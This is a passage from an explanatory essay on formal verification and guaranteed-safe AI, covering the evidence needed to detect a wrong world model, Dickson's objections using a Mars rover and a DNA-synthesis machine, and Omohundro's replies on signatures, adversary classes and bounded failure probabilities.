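where $z$ runs over the possible observations. For continuous measurements, the sum becomes an integral. The following table shows how many observations it takes, on average, to raise the odds against a wrong model by a factor of 20.

| Truth | Model | $D$ | Observations needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal noise of strength 0.12 | Strength 0.10 | 0.038 | 80 |
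| Hazard with probability $10^{-4}$ per step | Probability $10^{-6}$ | 0.00036 | 8,300 |

In the second row, nearly all the evidence comes from the hazard itself. One occurrence raises the odds against the model by a factor of 100, and each step without one lowers them by about 0.01 per cent. If the hazard is a fatal accident, the test detects the error only after somebody has died.

A long period without accidents is weak evidence too. To be 95 per cent confident that an unmodelled hazard has a probability of at most $10^{-7}$ per step, an operator needs about 30 million steps without it occurring.

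Observing the system cannot distinguish two theories that differ only in states the system never visits. A good gate makes this problem more likely, because it keeps the system away from the dangerous states where an accurate model matters most. Engineers can look for warning signs that are more common than accidents, such as near misses, or test the robot's grip on a closed course. They then rely on a model of how these signs and test results relate to real accidents.

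### Dickson's objection

Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs will not give strong guarantees about AI systems in the physical world in the near term. One of his examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to search for design errors in its landing system, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes only about 20 per cent of the failure risk to software.

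Dickson's main example is a machine that makes DNA, with a proof that its products are harmless. He argues that predicting how a new virus affects people would require simulating the human body over several years. In 2022, researchers simulated one very simple cell for 20 minutes, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need detailed data about a real body, and the buyer would have to know that the physical machine is the one described in the proof. Dickson expects better AI provers to help little, because the hard part is the model. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* makes a similar point, that a proof only moves the problem to showing that the world model matches the world.

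Steve Omohundro, a co-author of Dalrymple's paper, replied below Dickson's post that engineers build bridges that last for centuries using models with known limits, and that software could prove that a design follows the engineers' rules. Another participant objected that these rules work for people who want the bridge to stand, and that someone who wanted it to collapse could follow every rule and still succeed. Omohundro agreed that today's rules would probably not withstand a powerful adversary, and argued that proofs should therefore cover every action available to a specified class of adversaries.

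For the DNA machine, he proposed the much simpler claim that it would make only sequences a trusted authority had approved with a digital signature. The proof would then have to cover the machine's electronics and tamper protection, but not human bodies. The authority would still have to judge which sequences are safe.

They also discussed the container ship that lost power in 2024 and destroyed a bridge in Baltimore. One participant asked how anyone could prove that a ship will not lose power, since power sources never fail in a circuit diagram. Omohundro answered that proofs cannot prevent physical failures, but engineers can bound their probability and limit the damage. Such a bound depends on failure rates from data and a complete list of the ways power can fail.

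Another participant noted that guaranteed-safe AI requires only a proved limit on risk, not zero risk. Dickson replied that even a 1 per cent chance of producing a dangerous pathogen would be unacceptable, particularly if somebody is trying to misuse the machine. An attacker who can try 300 times, with an independent 1 per cent chance each time, has a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. This is a reason to require a lower limit, but it does not show that a low limit is impossible to prove.

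Dickson's examples show that a proof about software or a simplified model bounds only part of the real risk, but not that every useful bound needs a complete simulation. A model can leave human behaviour nondeterministic, and a claim about signatures can be proved without modelling biology. Dalrymple and colleagues add that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They also argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. Even if they are right, such a model might exist only inside the AI system, in a form nobody can audit.

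Omohundro's proposals make the necessary model smaller, but they do not provide $\epsilon$, which measures how often the model fails. In the same discussion, he wrote that he would like provable estimates of the probability that basic physical assumptions are true, but doubts that the philosophical foundations for them exist yet.
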